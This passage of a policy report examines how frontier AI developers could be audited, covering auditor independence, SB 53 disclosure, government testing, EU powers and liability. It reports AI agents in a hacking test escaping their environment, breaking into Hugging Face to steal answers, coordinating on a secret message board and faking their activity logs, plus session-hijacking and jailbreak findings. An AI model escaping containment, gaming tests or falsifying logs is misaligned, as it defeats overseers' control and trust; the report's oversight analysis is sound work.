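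AB 1 is still at the first stage. According to White, the legislature begins work in earnest on January 4, 2027. The bill's chances look better than SB 1047's did. The Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author, and Bonta's office is a sponsor, along with the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Newsom and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, have expressed support for new AI measures, though that isn't a promise to sign AB 1.

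Some individual employees of the affected companies also support it. Mowshowitz lists Jason Wolfe of OpenAI as a supporter of both bills, and reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called them urgent and hoped Google would support them. Nanda's hope suggests that Google had not yet taken a position.

The bill's opponents have been quieter so far. White's article, published the day after the bills appeared, quotes only supporters. The trade groups that called the Illinois audit premature have even more reason to object to AB 1, which has a lower threshold and places state-assigned staff on site. Mowshowitz expects critics to say that the bills protect the big laboratories from competition, and answers that the restrictions apply to those laboratories and would put them at a disadvantage. The whole package may also conflict with federal law.

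### What it would cost to make a release wait

A release gate, under which a model stays off the market until an outsider approves it, would be a much bigger step than AB 1. It would delay releases, since even a basic audit takes weeks or months. A larger team could finish sooner, but some of the work, such as an eight-week laboratory trial, can't be sped up by adding people.

Six weeks would be a serious delay in an industry where a leading company releases a new version about every two months. Cost is a smaller problem. Six basic audits a year, at an estimated $600,000 or less each, would total at most $3.6 million, which is under 1% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois counts as large.

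The state would have to pay for staff too. California's Legislative Analyst's Office expects enforcement of a separate AI ballot measure, which also provides for emergency orders, to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees and penalties. It also says AI companies might change their research or investment decisions in response. The cost estimate is only a rough guide for a pre-release gate, which would need experts for every release and not only for emergencies.

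Supporters reasonably answer concerns about delay by noting that competition already pushes companies to cut their tests short. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke in favor of SB 27, told reporters that companies largely don't follow some basic safety practices because "nobody has the time" and none will risk falling behind. If every leading developer had to wait, waiting would put each at less of a disadvantage. Dunmore's managers could give the biologists their full six weeks without worrying that a rival covered by the law would launch in the fourth, though rivals outside the law still could.

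Requiring an audit before release could also lead to rushed tests. If the law gave an auditor ten days to object and then let the release proceed, the auditor would run whatever tests fit into ten days. If the law set no deadline, one overcautious or overworked auditor could hold up a product indefinitely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related objection to another proposal for governing frontier AI. It argues that the proposal's evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that "do not yet exist" and on certified assessors who don't exist either, and that the proposal devotes only single sentences to building them, which would take several years. If the requirement took effect before the methods were ready, it would either block nearly every release or allow nearly every one.

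Auditing minor updates as well would add to the auditors' workload and delay urgent repairs. Imagine that Dunmore makes 50 changes to its product in a year, of which 40 are small adjustments to filters and instructions, eight are rounds of retraining and two are new models. If each needs ten working days of review, one team would need about two years to complete the 500 days of work, and would spend most of that time on changes that hardly matter. Some of the small changes would be repairs, such as a fix for a newly discovered way around the weapons filter, and these should not have to wait two weeks for approval.

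Delaying a release can also hold back people who would use the model for protection. Focal News reports that the National Security Agency warned in early December that some forms of encryption could be vulnerable with AI's help. Security teams trying to find and replace their weak systems would want the best model as soon as possible, particularly if attackers had something comparable. A law could let defenders have a model early while the wider release waited, and Anthropic already vets the users of Mythos. Vetting would then matter a great deal, because criminals want much the same abilities as a hospital's security team.

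### Checking again when something important changes

Most of these burdens shrink if the law requires a new review only after a material change. Dunmore might need reviews for its two new models and for three rounds of retraining that improved the model's biology or hacking skills. That would be 50 days of review instead of 500. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar mix of deep periodic assessments of management and safety culture, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly.

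New releases are an incomplete list of triggers, since the important event may be something that customers never see. Dunmore should probably also face a review when it:

- gives a model access to the internet, real computer systems or the company's own training code;
- loosens a safeguard or lets a new group, such as contractors, use a version without it;
- finds that the model's score on a dangerous task has jumped.

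Somebody then has to decide what counts as a jump. If the trigger is a 20% improvement since the previous version, Dunmore can avoid it with five updates of 6% each, which together make the model about 34% better (1.06^5 ≈ 1.34). The law should therefore set the threshold relative to the last version that an outsider reviewed. It should also let the outsider ask for a review, since a company in a hurry will tend to judge its own changes too small to need one.

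Embedded evaluators could shorten the wait further by testing the partly trained copies in February and March. In June they would only have to confirm that the finished model behaved as the earlier copies had led them to expect, which might cut the delay from six weeks to one. They would still need to run those final tests, because a model can gain abilities late in training, and a report on the March copy might be wrong about the model that customers get.

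Audit triggers also fail when nobody knows that something has changed, as the accidents of 2026 showed. Nobody at Anthropic decided to connect a hacking test to the real internet, so no rule about material changes would have prompted an audit. Catching such mistakes requires someone to monitor the model while it runs.

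## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditors

In Illinois, the audited company hires the auditor. Suppose Dunmore AI, the invented company, pays a firm $1 million for its first yearly audit. The law bars Dunmore from tying the fee to the findings, but Dunmore will need another audit next year and can hire any qualified firm to do it.

### How a paying client can shape an audit

Dunmore's managers could influence the audit without bribing anyone. They could ask several firms what they would examine, then hire the one that showed least interest in the contractors' accounts. Once the work starts, they could press for gentler wording. Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on these audits, warns that the reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, so Dunmore's lawyers would prefer "opportunity for improvement" to "material deviation".

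Brundage and colleagues argue that banning fees tied to results isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect future work, or future access to models, to depend on a favorable report. The concern about access applies even to a nonprofit that charges nothing. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. A specialist firm that audited five AI developers for equal fees, and did no other work, would get 20% of its fees from each.

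Auditors may favor the companies that pay them without realizing it. Credit ratings offer a rough comparison, because the rated company often pays for its rating. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

Auditors may also have a financial stake in the companies they audit. Many experts on frontier models own shares in the companies that build them, and shares in private companies are hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other experts help if they disclosed their holdings. A stricter rule might leave too few experts to do the audits.

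### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been hiring private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year.

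Under the old system, auditors had to renew their state certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Yet auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

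The sample was all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept the result.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the real cost of the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
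- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned up to 50% more than the least accurate ones.

Under the old rules, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For soot and dust, auditors reported only 7% of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59% over it on their visits. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

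The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants that could not choose or dismiss them. The old system's main fault was therefore its incentives, since the same firms could do honest work when they were rewarded for it.

The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, gives the fall as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The fall was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extreme readings at plants under the old rules account for part of the effect, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1%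 of readings.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them.

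### What carries over to a handful of AI developers

Central payment would be easy to copy. If five developers each needed a $1 million audit every year, an annual levy totaling $5 million would fund the audits, and no developer would pay more than 0.2% of its revenue. The state could then hire the auditors and decide what they examine.

Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and more of them volunteered than the researchers needed. If a state had only three capable AI auditors, Dunmore and each auditor would know that they would probably meet again within a few years. The draw might also send a firm that specializes in hacking to a company whose main danger is biological. The state could avoid this mismatch by assigning mixed teams, with a lead firm that hires specialists.

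The repeat visits worked because a second engineer could measure the same chimney in the same way. Part of a compliance audit can be rechecked like this, since two people can read the same test log or check the same filter setting. But a second auditor can't check a judgment about whether Dunmore's safety plan is good enough by repeating a measurement. There are also so few audits that rechecking one in five would mean rechecking just one a year. It would be better to redo a small part of every audit, chosen at random after the auditor has filed the report.

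A reputable AI auditor may be less likely to invent numbers, as the Gujarat auditors did, than to leave an awkward system out of the sample or give the company the benefit of the doubt. A second team that only repeated the first team's tests would miss these failures, so it would also have to ask what the first team had left out.

The plants cleaned up because the regulator acted on high pollution readings. In the year before the trial, it had disconnected about 10% of the plants from water or electricity at least once. Illinois's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, but not merely for receiving a critical audit report. Making auditors more honest might therefore change less at Dunmore than it did at a textile mill. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

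### Arthur Andersen and the accounting board

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

Enron provided less than 1% of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Andersen, so it doesn't quite fit Brundage and colleagues' warning about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients. The problem was that the partners who ran the Enron account stood to lose consulting work, which a 10% cap on revenue from any one client would not have caught. A state that wants independent AI auditors should therefore look at individual staff as well as the firm, and restrict what else the firm can sell to the companies it audits.

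Supporters of private auditing often say that auditors will be careful to protect their reputations. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites Andersen's collapse as proof that one fraud can destroy an auditor. The collapse does show that, but the risk to Andersen's reputation did not prevent Enron's failure.

Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects those firms' work and fines them. Three former chairmen of the federal markets regulator also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly. Congress did not require this, and companies still chose and paid their auditors.

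Inspecting auditors seems to have improved their work. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared foreign auditors whose governments allowed inspections by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, with those whose governments did not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. The two groups of countries may have differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would be.

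Evidence from Gujarat, which the researchers call tentative, suggests the same effect. At plants still under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately if engineers had recently rechecked another of their clients. Neither result shows that inspection is a complete solution. Brundage and colleagues note that accounting still has conflicts of interest and auditors who follow procedure but miss the larger problem.

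### Who could do the work

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety tests of frontier models. Their approximate figures, which may now be too low, were:

| Organization | Main work | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Loss of control and other dangers from models that act on their own | 21 to 50 |
| Apollo Research | Deception by models | 15 to 20 |
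| UK AI Security Institute | Government tests, including hacking | More than 100 technical staff |

The British institute had £66 million a year in public money, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had far less. Among private testers, SecureBio tests for biological risks, and companies such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs try to defeat models' safeguards. Private testers get most of their money from donations and payments from AI companies, so many already depend on a few donors or on the companies they would audit.

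A rough calculation suggests that there are enough evaluators for a yearly audit. If five developers each needed ten auditors for six months, the work would take 25 full-time people. Placing ten evaluators permanently inside each company would take 50. Both are manageable for a field of a few hundred, although those people already have other work and a state would have to compete with AI companies' salaries to hire them.

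The total doesn't show shortages in particular skills. Learning to judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a dangerous virus takes years, and a hacking expert can't do that job instead. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers to do part of the work, which would also bring in people with fewer ties to the companies. They think the field could probably provide basic audits for most developers but could not quickly meet demand for the most thorough ones.

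Large accounting firms could do much of the compliance work. They already check whether companies follow their own written controls, as James and Chase Malackowski point out in The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026). But these firms lack experience with frontier models. The testing organizations have that experience, but they usually test models and don't certify that a company obeyed a rule. The Illinois Act bars financial interests, and a shared research project with no money involved isn't one, so the column goes too far when it suggests that the state forbids testers who have research relationships with developers.

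### Can a deadline create a profession?

NetChoice (2026), a trade association, told an Illinois House committee in May that the required audit was impossible to carry out because there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. It said that a company could still face a $3 million penalty for failing to get an audit, and that the audits would become "theater". NetChoice asked legislators to drop the requirement, or to study whether the necessary auditors and standards could exist and delay the requirement until they did.

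NetChoice was right that Illinois requires auditors to follow standards that nobody has written for this purpose. The closest is AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations of models, which covers topics such as conflicts of interest and limits on access but not how to decide whether Dunmore "substantially complied" with a law. But NetChoice also asked in its testimony how an auditor could measure "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, which is a harder judgment that the enacted audit doesn't require.

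Supporters reply that auditors will appear because the law requires them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thinks the 2028 date will encourage firms to develop auditing expertise and methods. It also suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, which would answer part of NetChoice's complaint at little cost.

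The Malackowskis, who co-founded an AI assurance company and would gain from a new profession, offer historical precedents for it. The Chicago Board of Trade introduced standard grades for grain, so buyers no longer had to inspect every wagon. Later, in 1894, an insurance investigator opened a Chicago laboratory to test electrical products, and it grew into Underwriters Laboratories. But by the Malackowskis' account, a profession forms after someone works out how to measure the thing, and Illinois is requiring the audits before anyone has agreed on the measurements.

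Gujarat shows what can go wrong when an audit requirement comes before the profession. A court there required pollution audits in 1996, and by 2009 dozens of firms were selling them, but much of their work was worthless. 2028 looks like a realistic deadline for audits of compliance with a specific safety plan, because accountants know how to do most of the job. The risk is that auditors competing for a few contracts will lower their prices and the quality of their work before anyone checks the results.

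### Four ways to organize the auditors

| Design | Who picks the auditor | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-chosen auditor (Illinois) | The developer | Quick to set up | The developer can look for a lenient firm |
| State-assigned evaluator (California's AB 1) | The state | The developer cannot shop around | Evaluators may grow close to the staff or face political pressure |
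| Licensed independent verification organization (under study in Virginia) | The developer or the state, depending on the law | Keeps out unqualified firms | A license doesn't make a firm strict |
| Overseer of auditors (the accounting board's model) | The developer or the state, depending on the law | Someone rechecks the audits | The overseer may hesitate to punish one of very few firms |

An independent verification organization is a private body that a government licenses to check AI developers. Virginia has begun by studying the idea, much as NetChoice wanted Illinois to do. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition reports that HB 797 (SB 384 in the Senate) directed the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend how to license these organizations, through either an existing agency or a new one. Legislators could have a bill to consider in early 2027.

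The group also counts two California measures among the year's new laws. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for these organizations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering an AI audit. An Illinois senator complained that his next-door neighbor could be an auditor. Licensing and registration would largely solve that problem, but they wouldn't stop Dunmore from hiring the most lenient firm on the list. In Gujarat, auditors invented readings even though they all held state certificates.

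California's AB 1 would remove that choice by having the state assign the evaluators who work inside the company. But people who share an office for years tend to become friends, and an evaluator may hope for a job at the company. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, as would a waiting period before they could join a company they had overseen. Brundage and colleagues draw a related lesson from the 737 MAX disasters, in which regulators relied too heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft.

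If a state controls the audits, its governor could send a hostile evaluator to a company that had funded an opponent, or treat a large employer leniently. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, partly because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and partly to avoid giving any one institution too much power over AI.

One proposal is a nonprofit overseer like the accounting board, with standards that the government would approve. It would accredit auditors, have other auditors repeat some of their work, and fine or disqualify those who do poor work. Many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, to keep either from controlling it. The proposal's weak point is the small number of auditors. Accounting went from five giant firms to four when Andersen collapsed, and an overseer with only three AI auditors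 would hesitate to disqualify one.

A state could combine these designs. An overseer could license the firms, assign them to developers, pay them from a levy and recheck their work, similar to the package that worked in Gujarat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues did not recommend a way to pay auditors, because there had been little research on the alternatives, but they wanted progress by the end of the year. Six months later, Illinois adopted the model in which the company pays.

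### When the auditor gets sued

Suppose an auditor approves Dunmore's safety procedures for a fee of $1 million, and a criminal then uses Dunmore's model to cause $1 billion in damage. Victims might sue the auditor as well as Dunmore. If the auditor instead wrote a harsh report and Dunmore lost customers, Dunmore might sue the auditor. Either lawsuit could ruin an auditor that is a small nonprofit, even if the auditor eventually won.

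Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors who face liability will refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where outside checks matter most. Auditors would also be tempted to soften their findings if the threat of lawsuits came mainly from the developer. But giving them full immunity would be a mistake too, since a firm that could never be liable would have less reason to look closely.

They therefore suggest a limited safe harbor, which would legally protect auditors who act in good faith and follow recognized good practice. Victims should still have someone to hold responsible. A state could, for example, shield an auditor who carefully tested Dunmore's filters and missed a new way around them, but not one who signed the report without running the tests. But courts need a standard to tell careful work from careless work, and AI auditors don't yet have a settled one.

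### What people take a pass to mean

Even an honest, competent audit can do harm if people misread it. In the earlier invented example of a poor audit, a pass lowered the chance that a model was dangerous from 10% to 6.6%. Customers might treat that pass as proof of safety and connect the model to twice as many sensitive systems. If that doubled the harm a dangerous model would cause, the expected harm would rise by about a third.

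People who know the subject well also overstate what audits establish. Auditors give quarterly accounts only a limited review, and even a full audit of the annual accounts offers "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee. Yet Transparency Coalition says accounting firms assure the markets that the quarterly reports of Apple and IBM are true. Cooley lists greater public confidence in model safety among the benefits of AI audits, although an Illinois auditor can complete one without testing a model.

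Clearer reports would reduce the problem. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to confirm that any summary the company publishes is fair. A useful summary of Dunmore's audit might say that the auditor checked test records for one model, did not test the model itself, and has no opinion on whether it is safe. Advertising the model as "independently audited for safety" could be risky in Illinois, because the Act bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

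## Other ways to obtain assurance: disclosure, government testing, liability and insurance

The first Illinois audit reports are unlikely to appear before 2028, and neither California nor New York requires audits. Until then, anyone who wants to know whether a frontier model is dangerous depends mostly on what its developer chooses to disclose or must disclose by law. Government testers also examine some models, European regulators have new powers over the companies, and a developer that causes a disaster can expect lawsuits. Some people would rely on these checks instead of audits.

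### What SB 53 makes companies disclose

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The documents it makes public are the developer's framework and a transparency report for each new model. Section 22757.12 of the *Business and Professions Code* allows the same kinds of redaction as the Illinois Act.

The other half, incident reporting, is confidential. Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone at imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the state's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the company was using the model internally.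 Members of the public can also file reports, through the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. Starting in January 2027, the office must give the governor and the legislature a yearly report with anonymized totals, so there is no official count yet of the incidents companies reported in the law's first year.

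The law also protects some whistleblowers. Large developers must set up an anonymous reporting channel for "covered employees" and may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger to the public. But Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, explain that the term includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow definition to late amendments. A programmer outside the safety team who noticed that someone had switched off a monitor would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking.

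### An argument over two words

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within about five weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

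OpenAI denied breaking the law. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI acknowledged that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

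Disclosure worked quite well here. An outside group compared a published promise with a published safety report and raised concerns within days of the release, whereas a yearly auditor might not have looked at the model for months. But the group couldn't see the records that would have resolved the dispute, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

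A compliance auditor could have read the internal discussions and asked staff how they had understood the rule before the launch. If everyone at OpenAI had always read the rule the company's way, the auditor would probably have accepted that reading and recommended clearer wording. ARI warns that without outside verification, California may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, isn't egregious enough to settle from public documents.

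### The hack that nobody had to report

The attack on Hugging Face tested the incident rules. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, 2026, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. During a test of their hacking ability in a closed environment, the agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a secret message board that others had set up, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

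At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That is a defensible reading of the law, though it sounds absurd. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, from bodily injury up to mass death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk."

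Arnold and Llerena thought in July that it was unclear whether the agents had deceived anyone. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an investigation that found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the case for deception a good deal stronger than it was when Snow testified. It is still arguable whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so their laws have the same gap.

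The rule is also circular. A company has to provide details only if its model was deceptive or the danger had grown, but officials need those details to judge whether either happened. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report unexpected behavior and security failures before anyone is harmed, and would let an agency change what must be reported as it learns more. They would also give officials the power to investigate, because even a mandatory report need only be a few lines long.

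The public learned a lot about the attack, mostly because OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also chose the terms of the outside investigation. METR and Redwood agreed to examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help.

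State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack. Its reporting rules might have, but its yearly audits would have been less certain to help, since an auditor could easily have finished before June. After the attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

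### Trust without much verification

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. The guide, whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends the law as a way to gather evidence. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the results, and relies on the government to check what they say. Several contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the companies' reports.

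The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, similarly argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

The first year supports only part of this defense. Companies published frameworks and outsiders used them, but the checking of compliance is much weaker. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". *Trust but Verify* itself concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and fuller reports on serious incidents. It also leaves open how detailed frameworks should be, and the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that this matters a great deal.

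The quarterly summaries of internal use have a further weakness. A company must summarize "any assessment" of this risk, but the assessment doesn't have to meet any minimum standard. Arnold and Llerena warn that such rules reward a company for assessing less, since a thin assessment leaves little to report.

### Government laboratories

Officials can test a model themselves instead of relying on the company's account. The main bodies that do this are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute. Typically, a developer gives them early access under an agreement, and they attack the model or measure its abilities, then share their findings privately with the developer. The government may publish some of the findings later.

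Government testing worked well on at least one product in 2025. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found a way to take control of the computer sessions of people using ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a web browser. The attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. The institute's testers found these using access that customers never get, including to versions of the model without the usual refusals.

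CAISI can also examine models without their makers' invitation. Singer and Phillips-Robins cite its finding that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American ones. At that time, those models were below SB 53's computing threshold, so the state law would not have covered them.

A government tester's greatest advantage is access to classified information. A private biologist can judge whether a model's answer looks like something from a textbook, but someone with a security clearance may know which step real weapons programs have failed at, and therefore which answer would be dangerous. This is why Anthropic worked with the US nuclear weapons agency on a filter for nuclear questions. An Illinois auditor has no right to such information, and a state would struggle to provide it. Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the resources, expertise and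 political legitimacy to take the lead on national security.

State and federal officials could at least share what they know. SB 53 lets the state send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the federal government, but it doesn't mention sending the summaries of internal use, which are probably the most useful to a federal tester.

Neither CAISI nor the British institute was set up with the power to block a release. The Governor of California calls the prevailing approach in Washington "voluntary", and a developer could stop cooperating with CAISI or release a model despite its findings. Officials can also make mistakes, as the British institute's accident in July 2026 showed.

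### Europe's evaluators and regulators

The European Union has gone further than any US state. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in California, New York and Illinois. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

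Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A company that signs must write a safety framework and, for each model, a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the new model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. An open call for applicants lasting 20 business days can be enough to show that it searched.

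These terms require outsiders to test the model, which the Illinois audit doesn't. But the company uses the results to make its own decision, and it can proceed after an unfavorable test if it can defend its reasoning. A state that copied the second exception would need to monitor its use closely, because a company could offer poor access or a low fee and then truthfully report that no one suitable had applied.

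The Commission gained its main enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a company to reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, 200 times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois.

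This is a strong power to stop a model from being sold, but a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before it launches one. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exclusion could cover the Hugging Face attack, although the code would otherwise give a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Four months is too short to judge how well the Commission will use its powers.

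American states may still benefit, because a developer that has prepared a detailed risk report for the EU could show much of the same evidence to an auditor in Illinois at little extra cost. Arnold and Llerena also note that the Act allows European officials to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, but the federal government would handle those agreements, and they wouldn't give Illinois a right to the information.

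### Liability when the damage exceeds the company

Lawsuits could give companies a reason to be careful without officials having to specify a test. If Dunmore AI, the invented company, must pay for the harm its model does, it has to work out whether six weeks with biologists or a better filter would save more money. Dunmore knows its model better than any legislator, and it can change its precautions as soon as it learns something new. This is the best argument for liability over an audit, which tends to focus attention on whatever the standard lists.

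Now suppose Dunmore has $2 billion in assets. Its model has a 1% chance of causing a $20 billion disaster this year, and a monitoring system that costs $50 million would halve that chance to 0.5%. The expected saving for everyone is

0.005 × $20 billion = $100 million

so the system is well worth buying. But Dunmore can't lose more than it has. Its own expected saving is

0.005 × $2 billion = $10 million

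and a company that considered only its legal bills would not spend $50 million to save $10 million. Dunmore would need at least $10 billion at stake before the purchase paid for itself. If victims could prove their case only half the time, it would need $20 billion.

Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. The problem is less serious for Google, whose parent company could pay a $20 billion judgment, than for a young developer that rents its computers. But a pandemic could cost more than any company owns. Liability therefore works better for accidents of moderate size than for the mass-casualty disasters these state laws address. But managers also care about their reputations and about not killing people, which the arithmetic leaves out.

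Proof would be difficult too. If a criminal used Dunmore's model to help make a pathogen, the victims would have to show that the model's advice mattered and that a careful company would have blocked it. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system acted autonomously, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. This would help someone harmed by an AI agent that acted on its own, but they would still have to prove the rest of the case.

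AI developers can be sued before a catastrophe occurs. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants damages, penalties and a court order. After the Hugging Face attack, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests.

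In November, California followed with its own suit over OpenAI's testing. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) also accuses the company of misleading the public, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state calls OpenAI a public nuisance. A nuisance claim is useful to a state because it concerns a danger to the general public, so it doesn't depend on finding 50 victims.

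The suit may produce better evidence than SB 53 did, because a court can compel a company to hand over internal records and its staff to testify. The case will probably take years, and the company will contest each step. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). None of these claims has been proved.

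### Two offers of legal protection

Some legislators have proposed protecting companies from lawsuits if they submit to outside checks. An early version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, would have had the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could have defeated the claim by showing that its model was certified when the harm occurred, unless the harm was intentional.

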